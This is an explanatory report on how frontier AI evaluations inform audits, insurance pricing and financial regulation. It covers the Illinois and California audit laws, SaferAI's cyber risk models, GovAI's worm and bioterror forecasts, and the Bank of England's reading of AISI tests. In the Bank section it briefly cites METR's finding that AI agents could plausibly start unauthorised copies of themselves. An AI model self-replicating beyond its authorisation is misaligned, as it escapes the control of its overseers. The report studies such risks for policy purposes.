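| Who is affected | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Auditors that want a state designation | Anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law |
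| Main duty | Hire an independent auditor every year | Designated auditors report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in funding | Register before offering, selling or conducting such an audit |
| Key date | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 | The state must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029 |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but only Illinois requires developers to undergo an independent audit. A developer that fails to get one faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest developer the law covers, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of having no audit may be a stronger reason to comply.

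The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, sets rules for the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

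Under these rules, the developer still chooses its auditor every year, so a strict auditor may not get next year's contract. The developer can't pay more for a clean report, but it can rehire the firm that wrote one. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing the auditor itself or by fixing a term of several years.

The audit also covers less than an underwriter might assume. The auditor reports whether a large developer has substantially complied with its legal duty to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and with related duties. A developer could pass by faithfully following a framework that sets a weak threshold for dangerous capabilities. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail, which should help an insurer judge whether the developer will keep its promises. But the audit doesn't retest the model or estimate the probability of loss.

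Under the engrossed text, outsiders would see a summary and a redacted report. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general would also receive the redacted report. A supervisor might therefore know little more than an insurer who reads the developer's website, even though the auditor had seen everything.

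The engrossed text also makes it easier for evaluators to get early access. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send an unreleased model to a tester without having to produce the report required for a new deployment.

### Accreditation in California

California has started by regulating the auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organizations may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending one for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest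 or cybersecurity lapses.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, and the law expressly preserves a developer's right to operate without an audit. This creates a selection problem for insurers, since the developers that volunteer may be the ones that expect to do well. An insurer could offer better terms to clients that use a designated organisation, which would give developers a financial reason to take part.

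An earlier draft offered developers a much larger reward. If a certified model caused injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. The draft would have given liability insurers a clear reason to charge certified developers less, because claimants would have found it harder to win. But insurers could have offered that discount even if just as many people were harmed, and a lenient certifier would have been as useful to the developer as a strict one. Trout and colleagues also warn that a legislature may lock in a standard that has little to do with risk. The final version seems better for anyone who wants certificates to be informative about safety.

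AB 1405 has stricter conflict rules. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the client. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the audit's subject. Individuals may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) preserves, also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The enacted text drops that ban, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client may go easy on it during the audit and wait until the audit ends to seek a job.

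The provision on limitations may be the most useful one for an underwriter. The auditor's report must identify anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. The client receives the report and has no legal duty to publish it. An insurer can still ask for it as a condition of cover, and should be suspicious of a client that will share only the certificate.

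An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency may refer the case to the attorney general. But an auditor that follows every rule and honestly misses a fault may lose only some reputation. Registration is not a state endorsement. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California can satisfy several of the requirements by following their own profession's standards, which are well developed on independence but were not written for testing frontier models.

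AB 1405 defines an audit fairly narrowly, as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A capability test such as AISI's network attack would probably fall outside that definition. If so, the registration requirement that starts in 2029 will cover firms that check a developer's compliance paperwork but may not cover firms that test whether its model can break into a hospital's network.

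### Would insurers make better judges?

Trout argues that insurers have better incentives than developers to control risk. An insurer gains directly from every loss it prevents under the policies it has sold, and lower losses let it cut prices and win customers. An insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood also benefits when one fireproof house protects the houses next to it, a benefit the house's owner would ignore. If this reasoning extends to evaluators, an evaluator that must pay for the faults it misses will look harder for them.

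Suppose an extra week of testing costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of a $5 million loss from 2% to 1%. The testing reduces expected losses by $50,000, so an insurer that would pay the whole loss gains an average of $30,000 by ordering it. A certifier that would pay none of the loss would weigh the $20,000 against a small risk to its reputation, and might well skip the testing.

But the insurer's incentive is limited by its share of the loss. If the policy pays at most $1 million, the extra week saves the insurer $10,000 in expected claims and costs $20,000, so the insurer will skip the test too, even though it is still worth doing for everyone affected. If the policy excludes the loss, the insurer has no direct reason to look for that fault.

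Policy limits seriously weaken an insurer's incentive to investigate frontier risks. One test of catastrophic risk in the Illinois law is more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, while Trout and colleagues put current AI policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. An insurer with a $50 million limit would pay at most 5% of a $1 billion loss. It has good reason to look for the faults that produce ordinary claims, but much less reason to spend money investigating the disasters that most concern regulators.

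Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce safety risks. Trout disagrees but concedes that insurance can make clients careless and that insurers sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety. After some cyber incidents, lawyers provided by insurers have kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The insurer may then pay less in court while the client remains exposed to the same attack. An evaluator that answers to such an insurer could have a reason to keep quiet about faults it finds. Trout proposes to address these problems through public policy, in particular transparency requirements and clearer liability.

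A certifier's incentives also depend on who pays the claims. Some firms sell and underwrite policies on behalf of a carrier and earn a commission, while the carrier bears most or all of the losses. A certifier in that position earns more by approving more clients, much as an ordinary commercial tester does. An underwriter who hears that a certifier has its own money at risk should ask what share of each loss the certifier bears.

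### One firm in three roles

AIUC maintains AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and sells into the insurance market. Trout and colleagues compare how AIUC-1 and three other standards deal with hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source material, and certification requires passing third-party evaluations. The risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, recommends safeguards but doesn't require them. STAR for AI, which concentrates on security, has only a general control for invalid outputs. ISO 42001, an international management standard, doesn't mention hallucinations and calls for organisations to define their own checks.

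On this comparison, AIUC-1 looks the most useful to an underwriter because a client has to pass a test, not just show that a safeguard exists. Trout and colleagues compare this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. They acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more burdensome and changes more often than the others.

The report discloses that three of its authors work for AIUC, though the byline lists four people affiliated with the company. To limit the conflict of interest, the authors applied the same criteria to all four standards and relied only on the published texts. These precautions are reasonable, but the choice of criteria can still favour one standard. A comparison that gave most weight to low cost or stability might have ranked AIUC-1 last.

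A firm that writes the standard, certifies clients and sells cover can see which certified systems lead to claims and revise the standard within months. But combining these roles also creates two conflicts of interest. An easy standard brings in more clients, and after a loss the firm may be able to avoid paying by reading the same standard strictly, because a lapsed or misrepresented certificate can give it grounds to dispute the claim. AIUC-1's requirement for third-party evaluations helps with the first conflict, provided AIUC can't steer clients towards lenient testers. An independent body to settle disputes about certification would help with the second.

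Trout wants the judge of a risk to have money at stake, but legislators in Illinois and California want auditors without a stake that could bias them. An insurer that would have to pay if a developer lost a lawsuit arguably has a financial interest in that developer, so Illinois's rule might disqualify it as the developer's auditor. The law would probably still allow the insurer to set its price based on an independent auditor's report, which may be better anyway.

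### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body, in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues offer it as a model for AI. Property insurers funded standards and certification for electrical equipment because they were paying the claims for electrical fires.

The precedent supports testing funded jointly by insurers more clearly than it supports a single firm in all three roles. When many insurers share a laboratory, any of them may end up paying for a faulty product the laboratory approves, so as a group they want it to be strict. No single insurer can loosen the test to win a client from a rival. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in a similar way, and have used it to push manufacturers towards automatic emergency braking. For AI, many insurers might fund a laboratory together, with several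 accredited firms running the tests and each insurer setting its own prices.

Electrical equipment was also easier to certify. A laboratory could test a sample of cable and expect the next thousand metres to behave much the same, but an AI agent may change whenever its developer updates the model. Faulty wiring causes fires often enough for insurers to discover that a standard is too weak. A laboratory testing AI would get similar feedback on common failures, such as invented refund policies, and could correct its mistakes quickly. It would get almost none on billion-dollar disasters, and could approve dangerous systems for years before a loss exposed the error.

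## Turning a test score into a probability and a loss

If ten criminal groups each attack an insurer's clients twice a year and one attempt in twenty succeeds, there will be one successful attack a year on average. If each success costs $5 million, the insurer's expected annual loss is $5 million.

A more capable AI model then becomes available. After reading its test results, the underwriter expects two more groups to join in, each group to make three attempts a year, and 8% of attempts to succeed. None of these changes is very large, but they multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.88), so the expected loss nearly triples to $14.4 million.

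| | Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Cost per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 10 | 2 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| After, central estimate | 12 | 3 | 8% | $5 million | $14.4 million |
| After, low success rate | 12 | 3 | 6% | $5 million | $10.8 million |
| After, high success rate | 12 | 3 | 20% | $5 million | $36 million |

Before multiplying figures like 8%, someone has to justify them. SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, has published one of the more detailed methods for doing this. Its six steps are to define a scenario, split it into factors, estimate the baseline without AI, choose measurable indicators of AI capability, have experts link those indicators to the factors, and combine the results.

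### The scenario and its baseline

Murray and colleagues set out the method and applied it to cyberattacks. Cybercrime is too varied for a single estimate, so they classified attacks by attacker, target and type. Of the 560 possible combinations, they kept those that were plausible, common in the historical record and likely to change with AI. They settled on nine scenarios after several rounds of advice from four cybersecurity experts. They rated attackers on a RAND scale from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

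| Attacker's level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fake business emails | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| 2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Organisations with money or valuable data |
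| 3 | Ransomware | Small company |
| 3 | Ransomware | Large company |
| 4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure site |
| 4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure site |
| 5 | Espionage | Targets of interest to states |

Each scenario has the same four factors as the example above. The researchers then split the success rate further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines. They leave out any objective that an attacker could fail at and still succeed overall. The rest must all succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is

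P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed the steps before it. With ten steps at 75% each, an attack succeeds 5.6% of the time. If AI raises every step to 80%, it succeeds 10.7% of the time. A little help at each step nearly doubles the success rate, and an expert who is slightly too optimistic about each step would make an error of the same size.

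If an attacker can try two ways to complete a step, with independent chances of success p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. For example, a 30% chance and a 20% chance give a combined chance of 44%.

The baseline for ransomware attacks on small companies shows how much judgement goes into the figures, even before AI comes in.

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
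|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A separate range for each step |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives an expected loss of about $102 million a year across all victims. The researchers reached the figure of ten groups by starting with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by someone else. They estimated that roughly a third are gangs of about ten people, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. Some of these fractions come from industry surveys and others are assumptions. If half of the affiliates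 were gangs of about ten people, instead of a third, there would be about 16 groups and the expected loss would rise by some 60%.

They checked the result against outside data. The baseline implies about $21 million in ransoms a year from these ten groups. Scaling that up to all affiliates gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the data firm Chainalysis estimated victims paid worldwide in 2024. But this checks only the ransoms, which are a fifth of the loss in this scenario. Most of the loss is recovery cost, which is based on a survey of companies about their most significant attack and may therefore be too high for a typical one.

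Murray and colleagues also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although this is only one reviewer.

### Choosing an indicator

The researchers next need a measurable stand-in for an attacker's AI. They want a benchmark that the best models have not yet mastered, that other researchers trust, and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. From about two dozen cyber benchmarks, Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

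The researchers link each factor to one of two benchmarks, BountyBench or Cybench. Some links make good sense. BountyBench has tasks on breaking into public-facing applications, which is how the ransomware gangs in this scenario get in. Other links are very weak. The researchers tie the size of the ransom to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, though they concede that probably neither benchmark has much to do with ransom payments. They estimate that the best AI of late 2025 raised risk most in the phishing scenario. That estimate may be right, but it depends little on the test scores, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

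Both benchmarks will also stop being useful once models saturate them. In late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete just over half of the tasks in Cybench.

### The Cybench pilot

Before building the nine risk models, SaferAI tried the expert step on a single factor. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group is to create and deploy working malware after getting into a large American company by tricking an employee. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25% without AI.

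The researchers picked five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the group's AI could solve and gave a new probability. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to give a final answer.

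Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers removed answers from two who had misunderstood the question, so some averages are based on five people.

| AI available to the group | Chance of creating and deploying malware | Effect on expected loss if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | – |
| Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% | 20–40% higher |
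| A model that masters Cybench | 40–65% | 60–160% higher |

The experts worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. For the middle task, the final estimates in one group ran from 32% to 45%, while both estimates in the other were 30%. The group with the higher estimates argued that many gangs have limited skills, so an AI that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group argued that making malware involves many connected problems, unlike an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

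The two groups disagreed about what a given Cybench score means, so more accurate scores would not settle this. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and that evaluators should design tests closer to the real activity. AISI's simulated networks are a step toward such tests.

Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the group had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. One expert lowered their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Some experts also felt pushed towards higher answers because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

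### Nine risk models and five simulated experts

For the full ransomware scenario with small companies, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert faced up to 50 questions, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, although the researchers skipped factors already near their maximum. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and answered again.

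According to Murray and colleagues, a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts instead. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented experts, such as someone who leads authorised attacks on companies to test their defences.

Only the ransomware scenario with small companies has estimates from both human and simulated experts. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, their totals are lower than human experts would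 estimate, though nobody knows whether the human estimates are right.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. An insurer shouldn't find that agreement very reassuring, because all five were the same AI model given different instructions.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason for the falls was that the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average. Suppose the baseline has a 90% chance that annual losses are $10 million and a 10% chance that they are $200 million, for an average of $29 million. A simulated expert who says that AI makes losses "about $12 million", with a narrow range, has raised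 the typical loss but cut the average by more than half. An underwriter should therefore not treat either fall as good evidence that AI reduces risk.

Murray and colleagues also worked out how much each factor contributed to the change in risk, comparing logarithms because the factors multiply. In the attacker example, the higher success rate accounts for ln 1.6 / ln 2.88, or 44%, of the increase, the extra attempts for 38% and the extra groups for 17%. No factor consistently contributed most across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. An insurer that updates only the success rate after a hacking test will therefore often miss a large part of the change in risk.

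Two assumptions push the estimates up. The first is that defences stay constant, although companies will also use AI to find and fix their own flaws. The second is that attackers have the AI without any effective safeguards. If attackers in the example had a one-in-four chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected loss would be 0.25 × $14.4 million + 0.75 × $5 million, or $7.35 million. A safeguard evaluation could help estimate that chance.

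### Combining uncertain estimates

The underwriter in the example calculated an answer for each of three success rates, but didn't estimate how likely each answer was and treated the other factors as known.

SaferAI turns each expert's best guess and range into a curve that shows how plausible the expert finds each value. For quantities, it uses a curve whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Applying this formula to the success rate in the example (lowest 6%, most likely 8%, highest 20%) gives an average of 9.7%. This raises the expected loss to $17.4 million, from the central estimate of $14.4 million, because the success rate could be much higher than 8% but only slightly lower.

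Researchers use Monte Carlo simulation to handle several uncertain factors at once. A computer draws a value for each factor from its curve, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times. A small version that can be worked by hand has 8, 12 or 20 groups making 2, 3 or 5 attempts each, with a success rate of 6%, 8% or 20%. If all 27 combinations are equally likely, the expected loss ranges from $4.8 million to $100 million, with a median of $18 million and an average of $25 million. Six of the combinations exceed $36 million, the top of the range when only the success rate varied.

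This assumes that the factors are independent, which they probably aren't. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will want to try. In the extreme case, where the three factors are all low, all in the middle or all high together, the average expected loss rises from $25 million to about $40 million, although the possible values of each factor haven't changed. SaferAI allows for part of this by drawing all the factors in a run from the same expert, which keeps together the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about everything, but it doesn't model the link between success and the number of attackers.

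For ransomware attacks on small companies with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts estimated a most likely annual loss of about $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.75 billion. For an AI that masters both benchmarks, the most likely loss was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The ranges overlap so much that the estimates are more useful for showing the direction of change than for setting a price.

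These ranges show uncertainty about the average annual loss, but insurers also need to know how much actual losses vary from year to year. Even if the underwriter knew there would be 36 attempts, each with an 8% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance of no successful attack that year and a 6% chance of six or more, costing at least $30 million.

Rare, very expensive attacks make this worse. If one successful attack in a hundred cost $500 million instead of $5 million, the average cost per success would roughly double, to just under $10 million. An expert thinking about a typical attack could easily leave out the $500 million case. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately. Insurers usually use catastrophe models for this.

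### Are the experts any good?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. SaferAI could not check its experts' calibration directly, because nobody will ever observe the true chance that a particular kind of gang succeeds with a particular kind of AI.

Murray and colleagues used a weaker test, which checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as people who know they are in a minority arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some seem to have adjusted their ranges much better than others. But an expert could do well on this measure by sharing everyone else's mistake. There were also plainer errors, such as one expert's estimate with AI that was three times lower than the baseline, apparently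 made without taking the baseline into account.

An insurer that commissions this kind of exercise could add questions that will be answered within months, such as how many ransomware victims gangs will name next quarter, and give more weight to the experts who do well. Experts who predict ransomware well may still misjudge future AI, but having that record is better than having none. The totals can also be partly tested. Murray and colleagues say researchers should review a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual loss figures show no effect.

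### A forecast of AI-enabled worms

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has studied worms, a much more destructive kind of attack in which a malicious program spreads by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much damage would result if AI made worms easier to create, and focuses on worms that destroy or encrypt data.

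Halstead and Righetti estimate that the most damaging examples, the 2017 attacks WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Worse versions could plausibly have cost around $100 billion.

Both worms relied on tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. The tools leaked in April 2017, and attackers had used them in both worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that most of the difficulty lies in developing an "elite exploit", code that can take control of widely used software remotely without anyone clicking on anything. People who obtained one ready-made could do the rest quickly. The experts they surveyed broadly agreed, so developing such exploits is a fairly specific ability that evaluators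 can test for.

Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered waves of a survey between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each. They considered two versions of 2026. In the baseline, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI without safeguards.

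| Measure | Change from the baseline if AI has this ability |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 | Roughly triples |
| Total expected damage from such worms in 2026 | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |
| Expected damage from the first major attack, according to GovAI's risk model | Rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year |

The first two results are medians of the respondents' direct estimates. GovAI calculated the last from estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. It covers only the first major attack, so it should be smaller than the increase in total damage. The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed a lot about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Some of these disagreements may have cancelled out in the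 totals.

The survey also covered two ways of reducing the risk: keeping the AI behind safeguards on the developer's own servers, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before anyone could download it. The median respondent thought either would help, but estimates of how much varied widely. Some respondents doubted four months would be long enough.

No worm attack on that scale appears to have happened in 2026 so far, but this is only weak evidence about the forecast. If the true chance of an attack were 5% in the baseline and 15% with the new ability, the probability of a year without one would be 95% and 85%, respectively. Neither scenario describes 2026 very well, because AI did not stop improving, and Halstead and Righetti do not think the condition for the higher forecast has been met. When they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Claude Mythos without strong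 cyber safeguards.

The respondents' forecasts of when AI would gain this ability look worse. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Models then became much better at developing exploits in 2026, and Halstead and Righetti say both dates now appear conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would already meet the condition. If Haigh of the NCSC is right that open models will match the Astra models on cyber tasks during 2027, the condition could be met well before either date. An insurer that relied on the median expert in 2025 would have expected several more years to prepare.

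### Asking for the total directly

Some researchers think it is a mistake to break up the question of how much damage a new model will cause. They recommend describing the model to cybersecurity experts in as much detail as possible and asking them to estimate the total.

Experts who answer that question can allow for effects that a simple multiplication leaves out. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavy losses make companies spend more on defence, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would. The critics also distrust agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves.

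SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. People answering a broad question may picture quite different attacks, so their totals may differ even if they don't disagree about risk. The researchers cite older studies in which breaking up a question improved the answers, but admit that those studies may not apply here. They also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single total doesn't show, so that defenders can decide what to fix.

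They accept that their assumption of independent factors is a weakness and that two benchmarks are too few. They would like to check the detailed estimates against direct ones but haven't compared the two.

The critics seem right about the total, at least for cybercrime, where attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. But insurers have to revise their prices whenever a new model comes out, and a breakdown makes that easier. If a new test changes only the estimated success rate, the underwriter can update that figure without asking the experts to start again. Asking for both a breakdown and a direct estimate of the total is also a useful check. If the steps multiply to $14.4 million but the same experts estimate $40 million directly, the calculation is missing something. In the example, the gap could arise because the factors rise together.

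### Biology, where a trial is possible

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies similar reasoning to a rarer and deadlier event, an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. It supposes that tests show AI increasing the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that AI also produces significant results in a study of the operational side of an attack. Using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events, the report concludes that the annual chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

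That is a change from one epidemic in a thousand years to about one in 170. GovAI estimates the expected harm at roughly 10,000 deaths a year, or $120 billion. If those figures refer to the increase of half a percentage point, they imply about two million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. A regulator could use the estimate to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, but checking it against experience would take a very long time because there would be no such deaths in almost every year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

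Researchers can measure the part of this calculation about people's abilities by giving AI to one randomly chosen group, withholding it from another and comparing their results in a laboratory. A trial published in 2026 did this with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

This is much better evidence about uplift than a benchmark score, because it compares novices with and without AI, which most evaluations don't do, and measures how well they use it. The results show no sign that these models helped. But the percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, so chance could easily hide a real effect. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The 10-point increase in GovAI's scenario therefore looks unlikely for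 these models, as far as the tasks are comparable, but AI could still have doubled the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks for routine use because trials like this are expensive and each one covers only the models it tested. For some attacks a trial isn't feasible, because researchers can't recruit state intelligence agencies and randomly assign half of them to use an AI. Trials are feasible in biology, but their results arrive late. A regulator assessing a model released at the end of 2026 would have trial evidence about models more than a year older, and would have to ask experts how much the newer model would change the result.

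## How public bodies use evaluation results

On 1 April 2026, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two deputy governors of the Bank of England wrote to ministers about AI in finance. Breeden and Woods (2026) described an approach to regulation that treats all technologies alike, and reported that most firms at recent roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. By July, the Bank was telling firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing cyber threat.

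AISI's tests explain part of that change. The British case is unusually well documented, so readers can trace the results from the test to the advice banks received.

### From AISI's tests to British banks

| Document | What the authorities inferred about the models | What they told firms to do | Probability or loss stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 15 May | They already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, faster and at lower cost | Fix flaws faster, manage suppliers, prepare to recover, consider insurance | None |
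| *Financial Stability Report* and committee record, 7 July | They can complete long attacks on weakly defended test networks, but the tests don't show that they can reliably attack well-defended targets | Act on the May statement, and plan for a lasting rise in the number of flaws to fix | None |
| Governor's letter to Parliament, 9 July | Much the same, with cost and restricted access as further limits for now | Make sure that controls and recovery plans can withstand faster, more severe attacks | None |

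The main evidence linking AISI's tests to the May statement is timing, because the statement cites no test. But AISI did take part in the discussions. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, told Dame Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, that AISI met firms and regulators that month through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. The Bank and the trade body UK Finance jointly chair the group.

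The statement could cost firms money even though it created no new rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads it as a signal that supervisors will judge firms' existing controls against a more demanding threat. Under the same rule, a bank that takes a month to fix a serious flaw might have satisfied its supervisor in 2025 but not in 2026.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* reproduced AISI's chart of how long a task each model can complete, including the uncertainty around each estimate. The Bank also read the results more carefully than the authorities had in May. It noted that AISI's tests had no active defenders, and cited METR's finding that developers' best internal AI agents could plausibly start unauthorised copies of themselves, but not robustly.

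The Bank then argued that firms shouldn't count on these limits lasting, because models had recently overcome other limits faster than many experts expected. This seems a fair use of AISI's evidence, which is stronger on the trend than on the present level of danger. But AISI had measured progress at solving tasks, and progress at evading an alert security team could be slower.

### Three scenarios without probabilities

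The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, concluded that the danger depends on how much further models improve, how quickly criminals get them, and how quickly firms adapt. AISI's hacking tests help assess the first. For the second, the Bank used AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months. For the third, it relied largely on what supervisors learn from firms. Bailey said he couldn't publish the details of individual firms' preparations, so an insurer has to find these out itself.

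The committee considered three scenarios:

- In the best case, defenders use AI to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The main cost is constant strain on the staff who do the fixing.
- In the middle case, large firms cope, but trouble at a shared supplier or in a sector such as telecoms disrupts several firms at once.
- In the worst case, criminals quickly obtain much better models, unfixed flaws pile up, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement.

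The committee did not say how likely it thought each of the three scenarios was, and the expected loss would depend heavily on the probability of the worst case. Suppose the scenarios would cost £200 million, £2 billion and £20 billion, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The expected loss is £1.64 billion. Moving five percentage points from the best case to the worst raises it to £2.63 billion, an increase of 60%. Few experts could defend a choice between 5% and 10%, which may be one reason the committee gave no probabilities.

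The Bank's analysis includes losses from faulty software updates, which can cause outages without any attack. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Every fix carries some risk of breaking something else. If one update in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that installs 100 updates a month will have an outage about every ten months on average, while a bank that installs 2,000 will have about two a month. An underwriter who treats AISI's results only as evidence about crime will miss the losses from these outages.

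The Bank can supervise firms without a probability of disruption because its operational resilience rules already assume that disruption will happen. As Bailey explained, firms have to limit its effects. They prepare for "severe but plausible" scenarios, and he wrote that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as one. AISI's results matter to a bank mainly because they make a worse attack plausible, and the bank must then be able to recover from it.

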